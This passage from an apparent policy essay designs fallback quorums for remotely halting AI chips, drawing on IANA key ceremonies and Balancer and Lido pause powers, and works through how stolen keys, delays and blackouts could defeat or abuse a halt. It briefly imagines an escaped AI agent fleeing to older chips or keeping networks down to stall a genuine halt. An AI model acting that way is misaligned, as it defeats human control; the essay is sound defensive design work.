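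IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) now covers officers who can't attend. If signatures won't expire soon, staff reschedule the key ceremony. If time is short, officers may send their keys ahead, as they did in 2020. If that isn't possible, staff drill open the safe-deposit boxes and film the work. If staff can't enter either facility, they generate a temporary key in another hardware security module and publish it.

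Much of this would transfer badly to chips. Davies explained that IANA mainly guards against undetected access because it can replace the root key if it detects a break-in. A wrongful halt does immediate harm even if it is detected, and a chip with a fixed public key would reject a temporary replacement key. Four weeks also passed between the March options and the ceremony, which is too long to wait in an emergency, so deputies for a halt quorum would need their devices and authority long beforehand.

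### A reserve panel in other time zones

Deputies who live near their keyholders sleep at the same hours. A reserve panel avoids this by drawing on people in other time zones, who would be awake when the main keyholders are asleep. At 03:30 UTC in December, it is 19:30 in Los Angeles and 14:30 in Canberra. If the developer alerts the reserve members at the same time as everyone else, the reserve members can check the evidence during the first hour and sign as soon as the rules allow.

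With two reserve members, a 5-of-7 quorum becomes a 5-of-9 quorum after an hour. A thief still needs five keys but can choose from 126 combinations instead of 21. The greater risk is that governments stay silent for political reasons. Three allied governments among the original seven can stop the first quorum from forming by not answering. Once the reserve members join, if both are also allies, the five can halt the chips over the objections of the other four. Governments would therefore have to negotiate over reserve seats as carefully as over the main ones.

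According to Balancer's *Emergency subDAO*, the cryptocurrency exchange replaced one of its seven emergency signers, partly to have responsive people across more time zones.

### A threshold that drops after a delay

Balancer also permanently lowered its emergency threshold from four of seven signatures to three. The proposal, *[BIP-883] Emergency Safe Governance Improvements Q4 2025*, cited the risk of several signers being unavailable at once. If each signer answers in time with probability 0.5, the chance of reaching the threshold rises from 50% to 77%. The proposal wrongly described three of seven as a majority. It added that at least two separate organizations would still have to agree.

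Governments that refuse a permanently low threshold might accept one that applies only after a delay. For example, a 7-of-12 rule could drop to 4-of-12 three hours after a request. This could save many hours when most keyholders are unreachable, but it would not help on an ordinary night. In the earlier arrangement, with four keyholders each in Washington, Brussels and Beijing, only the Beijing keyholders are awake when a request arrives at 04:00 UTC. The Brussels keyholders wake at 06:00 and could supply the three missing signatures before the threshold drops at 07:00.

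As with grace periods for licences, the chip can't distinguish a keyholder who refuses from one who is absent. If the threshold drops based only on elapsed time, a thief with four keys can send a false request, wait three hours, and halt the chips even if the other eight keyholders are awake and refusing.

The designers could let the threshold drop only if fewer than seven keyholders have answered, counting refusals as answers. A thief would then need six keyholders to stay silent. If the thief has four stolen keys and doesn't answer with them, keeping two other keyholders away from their phones for three hours would be enough to lower the threshold.

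Letting keyholders object would make the attack much harder still. Any keyholder could send a signed objection during the three hours, and three objections would keep the threshold at seven. The thief would then have to silence six of the eight honest keyholders to keep the number of objections below three.

| When four signatures become enough | Honest keyholders a thief with four keys must silence | Refusals that keep the threshold at seven |
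|---|---|---|
| Three hours after the request, in all cases | 0 | No number is enough |
| Only if fewer than seven have answered | 2 | One to three, depending on how many have signed |
| Unless three keyholders object | 6 | 3 |
| Unless one keyholder objects | 8 | 1 |

If the limit were one objection, a thief would have to silence everybody, but one hostile government could disable the fallback in every real emergency. A limit of three is a reasonable compromise. A bloc of four could still insist on the full threshold, so the fallback would help when keyholders are silent but not when a bloc refuses.

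### Alerts to everyone and a short fallback halt

A thief would try to send the request straight to the chips so that no keyholder would know to object. To prevent this, chips could start the three-hour timer only when the request carries a signed receipt from a public log, whose operator alerts all twelve keyholders. When the timer ran out, the chips would require a second receipt confirming that fewer than three keyholders had objected. The log's operator could then block a genuine fallback by withholding a receipt, so using three logs and accepting receipts from any two would be safer.

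The delay also has to last longer than the period when all the honest keyholders are asleep. Someone who had stolen the four Beijing keys would start the timer at 04:00 UTC, when the keyholders in Washington and Brussels are asleep. With a two-hour delay, the threshold would drop just as the Brussels keyholders woke. A three-hour delay would give those four keyholders an hour to respond, even if the alerts woke nobody. If each responds with probability 0.9, there is a 95% chance that at least three object.

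In the remaining cases, the limits suggested earlier for a small emergency group would contain the harm. The halt would end after, say, six hours unless seven keyholders extended it, and the four could not order another until seven restored their power to do so. Two emergency keyholders could order a similar halt without the three-hour wait, so the slower design is for governments that won't let two people order a halt.

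### A halt order signed in advance

The fastest fallback uses the sealed envelopes described earlier. Keyholders sign a standard halt order in advance and leave it in escrow with custodians, who release it under agreed conditions. In the imagined incident, two custodians on night duty might take 45 minutes to check the alarm and release the order.

Anyone who can deceive, threaten or impersonate two custodians can then halt the chips, no matter how many governments signed the order. The order may also be out of date and list data centres that have since closed.

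Root-key operators have used stored signatures for a different purpose. At the April 2020 ceremony they signed nine months of material instead of three, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020). ICANN held the extra signatures, each batch covering a particular quarter, and released them on the usual schedule. On 16 November, Pavez (2020) sent the last batch to the company that maintains the root zone. A stored halt order could likewise be valid for only one quarter, so that chips with a secure clock would ignore a forgotten copy after it expired.

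Keyholders could also put only part of the approval in escrow. If three of the five required signatures were already there, any two of the four keyholders awake at 03:30 could complete the order, provided neither had already signed. A thief would need the escrowed signatures and two more keys. This works with a multisignature but not with FROST.

Governments would have to debate a fallback in advance, as they would the standard orders. Keyholders who first hear of a lower threshold during an emergency may well regard it as an attack. Stellar, a blockchain network, had improvised freezes of parts of its ledger after a software bug in October 2025 and a theft in February 2026. In *From Passive Upgrades to Active Governance on Stellar*, Barry supported a purpose-built freezing tool because people could settle its scope and limits while they had time to think.

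### Balancer's expired pause power

A fallback can also disappear before anyone needs it. In Balancer's second version, the team's power to pause trading expired after a fixed period, because the developers did not want future leaders, or somebody who had captured the leadership, to be able to freeze the exchange forever. After three months nobody could pause the central contract, according to Balancer's *Emergency Pause*. The developers had assumed that any serious flaw would appear by then, a belief that Balancer's *Vault Constants (defined in code)* calls "hopelessly naive in retrospect", but one took more than two years to appear.

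In April 2024, Balancer's contributors pointed out in *Payload PR* that the six-month window for pausing version 5 of one type of pool had expired. They added that a power to pause every such pool would have prevented all the losses from a theft the year before. They proposed a four-year window for version 6 and an end to new version 5 pools, but they had no way to restore the power to pause pools that already existed.

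On 3 November 2025 an attacker used a rounding error to drain both versions. Rekt's *Balancer* (2025) gives this sequence, in UTC:

- 07:46: the monitoring firm Hypernative detects abnormal trades.
- About 08:07: emergency controls have frozen every sixth-version pool that could still be paused.
- 08:39: the first copycat attack begins.

The older, fifth-version pools could not be paused and stayed open throughout. They suffered most of the damage, according to SecurityWeek's *DeFi Protocol Balancer Starts Recovering Funds Stolen in $128 Million Heist*, and BlockSec found that the inability to pause them worsened the losses and allowed copycat attacks. A response within 21 minutes did not protect these pools, and a larger or faster group of signers would not have helped.

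Chips could develop the same split. If a fallback group's authority is fixed in silicon and ends after four years, chips older than that would ignore its order while newer ones obeyed, and an escaped agent would have reason to move to the older ones. Permanent authority isn't clearly better. The contributors who proposed the four-year window warned that somebody might coerce Balancer's leaders into pausing the exchange and revoking everyone's right to restart it.

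Under Lido's CircuitBreaker, by contrast, a committee's power to pause expires unless the committee sends a test transaction, called a heartbeat, at least once a year. Lido allows heartbeat intervals from 30 days to three years. Only a vote of Lido's token holders can reinstate a committee that misses the deadline.

For chips, a quarterly heartbeat would renew the fallback group's authority and show whether its devices still work. But one missed date could silently remove the fallback, so chips would need to report the deadline weeks ahead. The main quorum's power should not depend on the same heartbeat.

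### Rehearsing a fallback with the phones down

IANA, which must test its continuity plan every year, held a tabletop exercise in December 2024. Staff discussed an invented emergency that required them to plan and carry out signing ceremonies under severe time pressure. The company that maintains the root zone took part, which exposed assumptions about what the recovery procedures could do, according to IANA's *Contingency and Continuity of Operations Plan Test Report* (2025). The published findings include no response times, and a tabletop exercise can't test whether a deputy would wake up to answer a call.

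A halt quorum would need live drills with test keys, each aimed at one way the fallback could fail:

- Organizers tell some keyholders, without warning the others, to ignore every call. Their deputies must sign alone.
- Six of the twelve keyholders stay silent, and observers check that the threshold drops after exactly three hours and that four people then sign.
- Four keyholders play thieves and send a false request at the worst hour of the night. The drill succeeds only if at least three of the others object in time.
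- Custodians release a stored order after a change of keyholders, to a test group that includes the oldest chips in service.

The most demanding drill would repeat the second and third with the keyholders' ordinary phones, email and internet switched off. They would have to use whatever backup they claim to have, such as satellite phones or embassy radio links, and contact details printed on paper. Organizers should not announce the date, because keyholders who expect a blackout will prepare for it, for example by charging their satellite phones.

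If the backup reaches each keyholder with probability 0.5, at least seven of the twelve would answer only 39% of the time, while at least four would answer 93% of the time. This is the argument for a lower threshold. But an attacker who can cut the phones will do so just before sending a false request. The chance of receiving at least three objections from the eight honest keyholders, which is almost certain on a normal day, would then fall to 86%. Pausing the timer whenever the networks fail would solve this problem, but an escaped agent could then delay a genuine fallback by keeping the networks down. If a blackout drill produces too few objections, governments should improve the backup links before they switch on the lower threshold.
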